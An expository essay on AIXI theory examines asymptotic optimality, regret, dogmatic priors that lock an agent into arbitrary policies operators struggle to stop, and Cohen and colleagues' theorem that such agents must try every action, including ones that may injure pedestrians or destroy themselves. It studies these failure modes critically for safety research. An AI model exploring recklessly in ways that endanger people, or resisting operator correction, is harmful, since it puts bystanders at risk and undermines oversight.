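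Adding a deadline would not repair this, because no deadline works for the whole class of environments. In the environments ν₀, ν₁, ν₂ and so on, action 1 starts to yield rewards at a step that can be as late as we like, and no agent can discover the change before it happens. Guarantees for simpler settings do bound the number of steps an agent needs. Leike would prefer such guarantees here too, but notes that they are impossible without further assumptions about the environment. Asymptotic optimality is an odd standard for an agent that discounts the future, since such an agent cares more about early rewards and the standard doesn't count them.

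The standard has a more serious weakness in environments with traps. In hell, every policy has value 0, so the gap between the agent's policy and the best one is zero. An agent that walks into hell on its first step is therefore asymptotically optimal in that environment from its second step onward. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it seems unavoidable when an agent has to learn in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The same problem arises with less extreme traps, such as when a household robot gets stuck in the cellar. The robot meets the standard if it learns to tidy the cellar as well as possible, even if the rest of the house stays untidy. Asymptotically optimal agents have to keep exploring, so they may well end up in such traps.

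### Regret counts what the agent has lost

Regret is a measure that does register the fall into the cellar. The regret of a policy π over its first m steps is

Rₘ(π, μ) = max E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π′, μ] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π, μ],

where the maximum is over all policies π′. It compares the agent with whatever policy would have collected the most reward from the first step, while the gap Δₜ compares it with the best policy from its present position. In Hutter's choice between heaven and hell, an agent that chooses wrongly has a gap of zero from the second step on, but its regret is m. It grows by 1 at every step, forever.

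The usual goal is sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per step, Rₘ/m, goes to zero. No agent can achieve this in both of Hutter's environments, since even choosing by coin toss leaves an expected regret of m/2 in each. Regret is a better measure of the reward lost through a mistake, but no agent can keep it sublinear in every computable environment. Leike proves that asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret if the environment allows agents to recover from their mistakes and the discounting meets mild conditions.

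Low regret doesn't imply strong asymptotic optimality either. The gambler who returns to the worse-looking arm at every power of two loses 1/3 of a reward on average each time, so these scheduled mistakes add less than 7 to the gambler's regret in a million steps. That is negligible, but the gap doesn't converge to zero. Leike makes the same point with arms that give rewards of 0 and 1.

The two measures can also conflict because regret does not discount future rewards. Suppose an agent must choose once between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by nothing, and a reward of 0.6 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first option has value 0.65 and the second 0.6, so the optimal policy for this environment takes the first. After 1,000 steps it has collected 10 instead of 600, and its regret is 590. This regret partly reflects the short-sightedness we built into the agent when we chose γ.

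### Experiments in small mazes

Asymptotic optimality guarantees nothing about how such agents perform in the short run. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examined this by testing simplified versions of the agents in simulated mazes. The standard maze had 10 × 10 tiles and one hidden dispenser, which gave the agent 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step it spent there. The agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so it had to stand on the dispenser, perhaps more than once, to discover it.

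One agent approximated a Bayes-optimal planner. It started with the correct maze layout and equal probabilities for every possible dispenser location. Exact planning required too much computation, so the agent planned six steps ahead and evaluated its options using 600 simulated futures. A second agent used Thompson sampling with the same beliefs and planning method.

The Bayesian planner did much better on average over 50 runs. The accompanying thesis, *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), reports that none of 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. After drawing a location, the Thompson sampling agent walks to that tile and waits there for the rest of its planning period, which is a slow way to search a maze. And if the location is more than six steps away, the agent can't plan that far ahead and does nothing useful. The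 Bayesian planner keeps moving because each empty tile it finds raises the probability that the dispenser is on one of the tiles it has not yet visited.

Some of this difference came from how the experimenters allotted computation. Thompson sampling plans in one environment at a time instead of a mixture of many, so each of its simulations takes less computation. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten steps ahead, the difference was smaller. Thompson sampling also beat an agent that learned without a model and explored by occasionally acting at random, a method still common at the time.

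Other agents in the study benefited only from information, not from points. The most effective of them walked over the dispenser and kept exploring, covering more than 90 percent of one maze by step 440. The Bayesian planner had the opposite fault of exploring too little. In a 20 × 20 maze whose layout it did not know, it settled for a mediocre dispenser in the lower part and never found a better one near the top, much as one would expect from Orseau's theorem.

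These results are weak evidence about which standard is right. All the agents were rough approximations, and the tiles were empty, walls or dispensers, so exploring took time and lost points but could not ruin an agent. The results do show that how an agent explores matters as well as how much. Catt later reported that an implementation of Inq, which has the strongest guarantee of these agents, outperformed Thompson sampling and BayesExp in similar mazes.

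## Does Bayes optimality make almost any behaviour optimal?

An agent with a bad enough prior can be Bayes-optimal and still behave absurdly. A universal prior looked like a safeguard against this, because it gives every computable environment some weight and so seems to let evidence correct any initial bias. Leike and Hutter proved that it is no safeguard. Their result is the basis for the charge that Bayes optimality is a trivial standard:

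1. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes expected value under its own prior.
2. Any universal prior is as acceptable as any other.
3. For almost any policy, there is a universal prior under which that policy is optimal.
4. A standard that almost any policy can meet does not separate good agents from bad ones.
5. Therefore, Bayes optimality does not separate good agents from bad ones.

Leike and Hutter draw a slightly milder conclusion, that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of programming language. The claim that almost any policy is optimal under some universal prior is a theorem with a short proof. It is much less clear that all universal priors are equally acceptable, or that a standard of rational action has to separate good agents from bad ones without relying on the prior.

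### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes an agent stick to any given computable policy π, however silly, because the agent believes that deviating would probably end all future reward. A commenter on the blog post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests, as an example, an agent that outputs "I am stupid" at every step.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and defines a new environment ν. As long as the agent has acted as π would, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to hell, starting with the next reward. Because π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments.

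The next step is to mix the two, using a small positive number ε:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε = 0.01, the new mixture ξ′ gives ν a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.005. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) This mixture still comes from a universal prior, because every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its weight in ξ.

Now suppose that the agent has followed π so far, and write ν(h) and ξ(h) for the probabilities that ν and ξ give to the percepts in its history h. Since ν copies ξ along this path, ν(h) = ξ(h). The posterior weight of ν is therefore

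w(ν | h) = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.990. The formula no longer depends on the history, so the weight is the same after one step as after a million. The agent learns as much as an ordinary AIXI would about what happens when it follows π, but it gets no evidence about whether leaving π leads to hell.

If the agent keeps following π, its value is V(π, ξ | h), because ν and ξ are identical under π. If it takes any other action, it expects hell with probability 1/(1 + ε), and otherwise its value is at most 1. Any other action therefore has value at most ε/(1 + ε), about 0.0099 in the example. Whenever V(π, ξ | h) is greater than ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

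Suppose that "I am stupid" earns a reward of 0.02 at every step, while silence would earn 1. Once the agent has learned what to expect from π, it values another "I am stupid" at about 0.02 and silence at no more than 0.0099, so it never tries silence. To make it stop, its operators would have to lower its expected reward to about 0.01. The same commenter points out that even this might fail if ε is very small, because an occasional stray reward, caused for instance by a cosmic ray, could be enough to keep the agent following π.

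### What the theorem covers

The theorem requires that π be computable and that its expected value stay above ε. If the value falls below ε, the theorem no longer determines what the dogmatic agent does. The agent may well abandon π, because it has little to lose by deviating.

In practice, neither condition excludes much. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 percent of the total weight. Only finitely many histories have that length, and π has positive expected value after each, so one can choose ε below the smallest of these values. The agent then follows π for all 44 steps, whatever happens. Its value at the start differs from π's by less than 0.01 in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

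If the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps and doesn't care about anything later, the policy doesn't even have to be computable, because a finite table can hold any behaviour over m steps. For every policy, there is then a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one for the agent's whole life.

The theorem matches each policy π with its own dogmatic prior, under which exactly one action is optimal at each step as long as π's expected future reward stays above ε. For finite lifetimes, however, Leike and Hutter also construct a single universal prior, the indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal.

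Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. Leike and Hutter take an ordinary programming language and put a random string of m bits in front of every program. At each step, the program receives the agent's action if the corresponding bit is 0 and the opposite action if it is 1. With m = 3 there are eight equally probable strings, so whichever three actions the agent takes, the program is equally likely to receive any of the eight possible sequences. Finding out which earlier actions were reversed doesn't help the agent, because each step has its own random bit. No action changes the probability of any future reward, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

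This second construction is more contrived than the dogmatic prior. Every program in the new language is longer than m bits, and the designer must know the agent's lifetime in advance. If the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions matter again and the result fails.

### Intelligence scores that can be reversed

The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is its value in a mixture, so it depends on the prior in the same way. Leike and Hutter prove three reversals:

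- If the scoring prior is fixed, some version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. One can pick a computable policy with a score near the minimum and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for that policy.
- If AIXI is fixed, some scoring prior gives it a score near 0. This prior puts 99 percent of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
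- Any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. Even doing nothing can come within 0.01 of the highest possible intelligence.

The score covers every computable environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all of them have a shortest program longer than 100 bits, yet the few with shorter programs almost completely determine an agent's score. Changing the programming language changes which environments are among those few.

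Pareto optimality can't replace Bayes optimality as a standard, because every policy satisfies it. Leike and Hutter prove this using environments that each only have to store one finite history and one action. The proof therefore also covers uncomputable policies and much smaller classes of environments, such as those with finitely many internal states.

### The agent that predicts one bit in three

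A universal agent can fail even on easy problems such as sequence prediction, where it guesses the next bit of a sequence and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Exploration is harmless here because the guesses don't affect the sequence. Suppose the policy π guesses every third bit correctly and the others incorrectly. It earns 1/3 per guess on average, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI keeps giving π's wrong answers, even though it learns to predict its own rewards and so can tell in advance which answers are wrong.

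The same construction can trap AIXI on a mediocre arm of a bandit, or in any loop of states that yields some reward. According to Leike and Hutter, Bayesian agents in general have this weakness if their designers can reweight the prior freely, except in cases such as certain ergodic environments with an ever-growing horizon.

An agent that cares only about its next reward does succeed at sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter describe it as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", but hell starts immediately and so affects the next reward too. The agent can ignore the threat because the condition that π's value must stay above ε fails. Once the agent has learned the sequence, it knows when π's next guess is wrong, and following π is then worth almost nothing to it. It therefore loses almost nothing by giving the right answer. When it does, it receives a reward of 1, which is impossible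 in ν, so it permanently stops expecting hell.

An agent that looks even slightly further ahead is less safe. Suppose π is about to guess two bits incorrectly and the third correctly, and then repeats this pattern. Under geometric discounting, following π is worth

γ² / (1 + γ + γ²),

which is about 0.3 for γ = 0.9. With ε = 0.01, an agent that knows the sequence leaves π only if γ is below about 0.105, meaning that the next reward carries almost 90 percent of the total weight. With ε = 0.0001, γ would have to be about 0.01 or less. For any γ above 0, a small enough ε keeps the agent guessing wrongly two thirds of the time.

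### Must all universal priors count equally?

A universal prior can still be dogmatic for AIXI, although in pure prediction universality is nearly enough to make a prior good. If a predictor using a universal prior observes any computable sequence, changing the programming language that defines the prior changes the bound on its number of errors only by a constant. The predictor receives the next bit whatever it believes, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. AIXI has no comparable guarantee because its data depend on its actions, which depend on its prior, so the prior's bias can last forever.

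Excluding bad priors in a principled way requires knowing which programming languages are natural. Researchers usually frame this as a question about universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program, because each machine corresponds to a language. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) illustrates the problem with a string s of a million random bits. An ordinary machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, and produces it from random input with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, outputs s if its input is 0, and if its input starts with 1, it runs the rest as U_nice would. U_bad is therefore also universal, but it outputs s from random input with a probability of at least one half.

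Müller observed that U_bad can imitate U_nice by reading a single extra bit, whereas U_nice needs a description of the million-bit string to imitate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general. Müller therefore defined a random walk over all universal machines. Each step feeds the current machine one random bit, which makes it behave like another machine from then on, and the walk moves to that machine if it is universal. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, those frequencies would weight each machine independently of any initial choice of language.

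Müller proved that no such frequencies exist. There is an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. The walk has a positive chance of entering this chain and never leaving it. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Some restricted sets of machines have stable frequencies, but none of these sets is uniquely natural, because any computable relabelling of the output strings turns one such set into another that works just as well. Müller expects the same ambiguity to prevent any other way of removing the dependence on the machine, since relabelling the strings only renames the things they describe.

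The negative result shows that this method cannot single out one machine, and the relabelling argument gives good reason to doubt that another method could. But the result doesn't show that all machines are equally good. Müller still considers 2^(−1,000,000) clearly a better answer than one half for the probability of s. It seems reasonable to reject U_bad without a formal definition of naturalness, just as one can reject a ridiculous map without knowing which projection is best.

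### Limits on compiler length

Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine U can imitate each other by means of short compilers. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compilers for the machines in their proofs:

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
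| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K is again the length of the shortest program on U, so K(U) is the length of the shortest program that lets U run a copy of itself. For a lifetime of a million steps, the bound for running U on the indifference machine is a million bits, so a limit on compiler length could plausibly exclude that machine. For a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the corresponding bound is only 7 bits.

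No realistic limit could be that strict. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) review proposals for a standard language in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* In 1965, Andrei Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a language without being arbitrary, but thought that reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits. Leonid Levin hoped the difference would be tens of bits. John Tromp's very compact language has a universal program of 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues make a rougher estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the interpreters of early home computers. A limit loose enough for ordinary languages would therefore also allow a language in which leaving π very probably leads to hell.

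The bound in the other direction is more useful because it includes K(π). If π contains a million arbitrary actions, the bad machine may need a compiler of about a million bits, and a limit on compiler length could exclude it. But "always do nothing" is a very short program, so the compiler for its dogmatic machine need be little longer than K(U). A limit on compiler length therefore works mainly against complicated dogmas. Leike and Hutter note that such limits also leave open the choice of the standard machine U.

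Kolmogorov's few hundred bits matter for a prior, though they may be negligible for the complexity of *War and Peace*, his example. Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, as it does in the weight 2^(−K(ν)). A difference of 100 bits changes that weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

### Symmetry and experience

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proposes a different requirement, that the universal machine be symmetric. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an environment's mirror image is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. A symmetric machine gives the two equal complexity. Any universal machine can be made symmetric by making every program begin with a keyword that determines whether its rewards count as positive or negative. An agent that ignores its rewards then has an intelligence of exactly 0, which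 is sensible.

Symmetry weakens the dogmatic prior but does not remove it. Suppose the policy π ignores rewards. A symmetric prior that gives high weight to an environment where leaving π leads to hell must give equal weight to one where leaving π leads to heaven. If both environments behave like the same symmetric mixture until the agent leaves π, the agent cannot tell them apart while it follows π. The expected value of leaving is therefore about 0, midway between hell and heaven, and the agent leaves once it expects less than that from following π.

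But if π responds to rewards, even trivially, its mirror image responds differently. In the environment where leaving leads to heaven, the first such difference already counts as leaving. When heaven doesn't follow, the agent rules that environment out and faces only the threat of hell.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also considers symmetry a candidate for an inherently desirable property, while calling such properties "elusive".

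Experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. According to *Universal Intelligence*, the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but natural choices of machine made little difference for simple agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested this by sampling random programs from a simple universal machine based on the minimal programming language BF. Agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine did not alter the overall pattern. They accept that problematic machines exist, but the first and only machine they tried worked sensibly, which suggests that such machines are not rare. They note that this is a single data point. It also concerns the scoring of agents, not the behaviour of an AIXI that uses the machine as its prior. In the discussion of *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily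 stupid*, participants guess that an ordinary language such as C++ would also be safe, but nobody has a proof.

A stricter policy is to rely only on results that hold for every universal machine. Müller now does this for statistical claims in a theory of first-person experience, which derives the chances of a person's next experience from algorithmic probability. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate the theory in *Realism about the external world*. The same policy would preserve some results about AIXI, such as the proof that its estimates of its own policy's value become accurate, but almost none about which actions it takes.

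It is therefore implausible that all universal priors are equally acceptable, although nobody has a satisfactory criterion for rejecting the bad ones. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that universality does not make a prior good.

### Does "optimal for some prior" matter once the prior is fixed?

Bayes optimality is defined relative to a stated prior, and once that prior is fixed, most policies are not Bayes-optimal. In the two-button example with equal weights and γ = 0.9, an agent that never tries B is not Bayes-optimal, even though some other prior would make this choice optimal. Similarly, logic is not trivial just because almost any conclusion follows from some set of premises. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* similarly argues that AIXI remains optimal at what its designers told it to do, but that they may have told it to do the wrong thing.

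Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. If chess-related environments had the shortest programs in the machine's language, the Legg-Hutter score would measure chess intelligence.

This reply works for a designer, who chooses the prior and can calculate what follows from it. But the charge of triviality is largely correct for an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour. Almost anything the agent does over a finite period is compatible with Bayes optimality under some universal prior, so the observer can't call it a mistake without making assumptions about the agent's beliefs.

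When a reader asked why *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* didn't simply recommend Bayes optimality, its first author, Michael Cohen, replied that almost all policies are Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so one can say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn. Cohen thinks such an agent still balances learning against safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing guarantees that the balance is right. Cohen therefore thinks designers should also use a trusted mentor to guide the agent if they have one.

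### Is a standard of rationality meant to guarantee success?

The remaining premise is that a useful standard must separate good agents from bad ones. Bayes optimality separates agents that act well on their beliefs from agents that don't, but it does not assess the beliefs themselves. A person who is convinced that the bridge ahead will collapse acts rationally by refusing to cross it, even if the bridge is sound and the belief is foolish.

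In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) object to economic theory's standard that beliefs are rational if they are coherent, which in practice means having a prior over everything that could matter. They argue that this standard is too weak, since it does not distinguish rational beliefs from irrational ones and cannot explain how anyone should arrive at a prior. They also think it is too strong, because people often lack the information to form one.

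The dogmatic agent illustrates the weakness because it is coherent yet almost certain of a specific threat for which it has no evidence. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls this kind of predicament "Bayesian paranoia".

*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, an essay by a defender of the theory, argues that this is less of a problem. The choice of machine gives AIXI some initial knowledge, much as some ideas are easier to express in one language than in another. If that knowledge implies that exploring is too risky, not exploring is "a reasonable feature not a bug". AIXI still learns from whatever it observes, so its operators can correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history as data instead of waiting for it to explore.

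Supplying a history works very well against the simple dogmatic prior. If the history contains one departure from π followed by any positive reward, the posterior weight of ν drops to zero.

However, it can't work against every universal prior. Suppose the operators supply a million steps of data. An environment can copy ξ for the first million steps, whatever actions those steps contain, and send the agent to hell if it departs from π afterward. The data are not evidence for or against this environment, so the same calculation applies and its posterior weight stays at 1/(1 + ε). The new environment is also not much more complicated than ν, since a program can specify the number one million in about 20 bits.

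A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* raises the opposite worry: a prior could give high weight to a world just like ours except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results. No safe training period could refute that belief, and the agent would have strong reason to blow up the sun.

Supplying data therefore helps only if the prior is already reasonable enough to generalize sensibly from the data. Leike and Hutter prefer to add exploration to the agent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. Either change can free an agent from a dogmatic prior without anyone having to identify the false belief. But the agent is then no longer Bayes-optimal, because it sometimes takes actions that it believes will probably send it to hell.

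## Does asymptotic optimality make an agent reckless?

If an agent believes that an action will probably ruin it, and that belief is mere dogma, taking the action can save it. But the agent can't tell beforehand whether the belief is true, and if it is, the action will ruin it.

### Early warnings

Lattimore and Hutter saw part of the problem when they defined asymptotic optimality, since the standard counts an agent trapped in hell as optimal. For this reason, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues group the standard with approaches that treat every error as recoverable in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They object that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

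One complaint about asymptotic optimality is that an agent can cause disasters and still meet the standard. Leike and Hutter added that the standard seems to require agents to risk disasters. BayesExp, an agent that meets the weak version, has to take exploratory actions that it "knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous".

BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, regardless of expected reward, and this threshold falls over time. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that a door leads to hell, and going through would settle the question. The expected information gain is only about 0.08 bits, but the threshold eventually falls below that, and the agent goes through the door once nothing more informative is left to explore.

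Cohen and colleagues proved that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments has much the same problem as BayesExp, however it decides when to explore.

### Why the agent must try everything

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 0.8 at every step as long as it waits for the lights before crossing the road. It could also cross without waiting, which takes five steps and earns nothing. It has done this three times. Can it now stop crossing this way for good?

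A context is a set of histories that a program can recognise, such as all histories that end with the robot at the kerb. The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment does not get arbitrarily close to 1 over time. The assumption holds for the robot, because its value is 0.8.

Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove their "try everything" lemma. For any computable deterministic policy π, any context that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often follow π from that context for m steps in a row.

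The proof begins with a single step, here the first one into the road:

1. Suppose the robot comes back to the kerb infinitely often but takes this step only three times in its whole life.
2. Construct a second environment, ν. It behaves exactly like the true environment μ until the robot takes the step for the fourth time. From then on, every reward is 1. A program can recognise the kerb and count to four, so ν is computable.
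3. The robot gets the same percepts in ν as in μ for as long as it doesn't take the step a fourth time. It therefore acts the same way in both, and never takes it.
4. In ν, heaven is one step away whenever the robot is at the kerb, so the best attainable value there is 1. The robot's own value is still 0.8. The gap is 0.2 at every visit, forever.
5. The robot is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal in ν. But ν belongs to the class of computable environments, so the robot doesn't meet the standard.

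The number three is arbitrary. Even after a million failed attempts, there is still a computable environment in which the next attempt leads to heaven. So a strongly optimal agent must take the step infinitely often.

A randomized agent can't avoid this by keeping some small chance of a fourth attempt. If it never makes the attempt over infinitely many visits, that chance must have shrunk toward zero, so it eventually adds almost nothing to the robot's value in ν, and the gap remains.

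Applying the same argument to each step shows that the robot makes the full crossing infinitely often. Because it takes the first step infinitely often, the context "one step into the road" also occurs infinitely often. The robot must therefore take the second step from there infinitely often, then the third, and so on up to the fifth.

The proof relies on heaven always being one step away, so that discounting can't make it less attractive. If the robot had to cross for five steps without reward before reaching heaven, the crossing would be worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, with γ = 0.9. That is less than the 0.8 it already has, so it would have no reason to set out.

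The construction reverses the dogmatic prior by replacing hell with heaven. A Bayes-optimal agent can dismiss ν if ν's posterior weight is tiny, but asymptotic optimality doesn't weight environments by their probability.

### Destruction or incapacity

Some of the things an agent can try are dangerous. Suppose that each time the robot crosses without waiting, a lorry crushes it with a probability of at least ε = 0.01. Its chance of surviving n separate crossings is then at most

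(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The robot's chance of surviving 500 crossings is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. For 1,000 crossings, it is about 0.004 percent. The lemma requires the robot to cross infinitely many times if it keeps returning to the kerb, so its chance of surviving every crossing is zero.

The theorem generalizes this to any event, meaning any condition on the agent's complete history. An event is accessible infinitely often if some computable policy, followed for some fixed number of steps from some recurring context, would cause it with a probability above some fixed ε every time. Otherwise Cohen and colleagues say that the event "becomes inaccessible". Their theorem is:

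*If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for every event E, with probability 1, E happens or becomes inaccessible.*

When E is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. Defining it as receiving zero reward forever, for example, would include an agent that had first arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere. The theorem requires only that some definition exists. They suggest that a sceptic could in principle use a formal model of their own brain, and count an agent as destroyed if the model would output that it is.

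The theorem covers what happens to everyone else as well as to the agent, though the title of their paper is only about the agent. E might be "the robot injures a pedestrian" or "the robot floods the building". If such an event stays within the agent's reach, it is just as certain to happen. The lemma applies equally to harmless and even excellent events.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that contain them. Plaut and colleagues say that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality had seemed much less demanding than low regret.

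### Less demanding versions of the standard

The weak version allows mistakes that take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, so it requires the agent to try everything only in contexts that occur regularly, meaning in a share of all steps that doesn't fall to zero. It therefore implies that, with probability 1, every event happens or stops being regularly accessible.

Suppose a dangerous gate is open only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A strongly optimal agent has to keep going through it, because there might be a heaven behind it, which the agent would otherwise miss at infinitely many steps. With geometric discounting, a weakly optimal agent can ignore the gate, because the steps at which the gate matters make up a share of its life that shrinks to zero. If the gate is open at every hundredth step instead, both agents have to keep going through it. Weak optimality therefore offers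 a delivery robot little protection, because roads and staircases don't become rarer as the robot gets older.

Rare opportunities also explain why the strong version requires such elaborate exploration. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t will explore infinitely often. But if the gate is open only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the probabilities at those steps add up to only 2, so the agent will almost certainly explore only finitely often while the gate is open. Cohen and colleagues give a similar example to show why simple random exploration fails in this class.

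Another way to relax the standard is to tolerate a small permanent gap, as Kim and Lee do for their agent AIQI, but this doesn't remove the problem either. In step 4 of the proof, the robot's gap is 0.2, so a tolerance of 0.1 still disqualifies it. An agent may stop trying things only if its value already differs from 1 by no more than the tolerance. In any case, AIQI picks random actions at a fixed rate. If that rate is one step in a thousand, and one of its ten available actions is always fatal, it survives for 10,000 steps on average.

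### Is the class of environments too wide?

A researcher who helped prove the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think so and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the matter and might be missing out on something wonderful every day. He later recognised this as the moment when asymptotic optimality stopped being an option for him.

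Most people would reply that the boy knew enough about gravity not to jump. The proof depends on environments that behave normally for years and then, on the next attempt, start giving maximal reward forever, and it is unclear why an agent should care about those environments.

The class has to include the real world, and it does if the universe is computable, a hypothesis Lattimore and Hutter call the strong Church-Turing thesis. But the need to include the real world is no reason to require good performance in every other environment in the class. A Bayes-optimal agent can use the same class and give negligible weight to the environment where people can fly.

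In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objects that the theorem concerns agents that must cope even with universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader claims to know that they won't change, and so to be able to do well without exhaustive exploration. Michael Cohen agrees that an optimal policy for the real world exists and that someone could follow it, but he would say only that the reader is "pretty sure" about tomorrow's physics. He adds that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, we still have to choose between forgoing some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies with it, and destroying ourselves. His example of forgoing knowledge is slowing down science in areas where a discovery might be catastrophic.

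The heaven in the proof doesn't have to break any physical law, which makes Cohen's reply stronger. The robot's reward comes from a supervisor or a program, and a supervisor might decide, for reasons of their own, to give the maximal reward from the fourth crossing onward. The maximal reward doesn't have to last forever, either. With γ = 0.9, 44 steps of it have a value of 0.99, compared with the robot's 0.8. To avoid the lemma's conclusion, we would have to rule out strange supervisors as well as strange physics.

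Physical knowledge does help with actions that are certainly fatal. If the robot gets no further reward after being crushed by a lorry in every environment in the class, then driving under a lorry can't lead to a heaven, and the robot needn't try it. But the robot would usually survive crossing without waiting, so a heaven may follow that action even in ordinary environments, and an asymptotically optimal agent must still take such risks.

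We could restrict the class further, for instance to environments where all rewards follow a fixed schedule that the agent knows. The guarantee then holds only if the real world meets that restriction, and imposing it in effect gives zero prior weight to all other environments. The objection is therefore a good reason not to demand optimality in all computable environments, but it doesn't show that an agent could meet that demand safely.

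### Is "incapacitated" a fair description?

The theorem's second possibility sounds almost as bad as the first. Catt, another co-author, summarises the result in a thesis by saying that the agent will eventually be incapacitated, "essentially it will die".

Cohen and colleagues defend the word "incapacitated" in a footnote. A chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would also lose a great many other abilities. Even a pen can be dangerous, as psychiatric hospitals know, so a person with no access to anything dangerous can't do very much.

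That is plausible for an agent on its own in an ordinary city. If the robot can no longer get itself crushed, it has most likely lost its wheels or become stuck in a cellar. But the formal condition also covers less harmful cases. For example, the city might put up barriers that rise whenever the lights are red, which would stop the robot from crossing at the wrong moment but leave all its other abilities intact. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents do something similar for small children when they try to ensure that exploration can lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

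The condition also covers dangers that remain but keep shrinking. Suppose the robot's chance of being crushed is 1/4 at the first crossing, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, because drivers grow more careful. These chances eventually fall below any fixed positive ε, so the robot's destruction counts as inaccessible. Yet a robot that takes every crossing has a chance of exactly ½ of being destroyed. An "inaccessible" event can therefore still happen, and a robot that survives has lost no abilities.

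"Destroyed or incapacitated" is thus a fair forecast for an unprotected agent in a world that stays dangerous, but it is an interpretation of the theorem. The theorem proves that the agent's own caution can't keep it safe in the long run, so something about its situation has to put the danger out of reach.

### What if there is a heaven?

The No Heaven assumption is weaker than its name suggests, because it allows the agent to receive the maximal reward infinitely often. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, for example, the value with γ = 0.9 never exceeds 0.53. The assumption fails only if the agent's value repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1, which requires that the agent can expect near-maximal rewards over nearly all of its effective horizon.

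An agent in that position can stop exploring with little loss, because a value of 0.999 is at most 0.001 below the best attainable value. Designers could arrange this by giving the agent near-maximal reward forever and building it to recognise that they had done so. But Cohen and colleagues note that this would basically amount to freezing the agent's policy. The agent would have nothing left to learn, and its reward would no longer indicate which tasks to perform.

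An undiscovered heaven doesn't help, because the gap in step 4 depends on the robot's own value, which stays at 0.8 even if a heaven exists three streets away. Until the robot finds that heaven, the standard requires it to keep trying everything, including things that might destroy the robot first.

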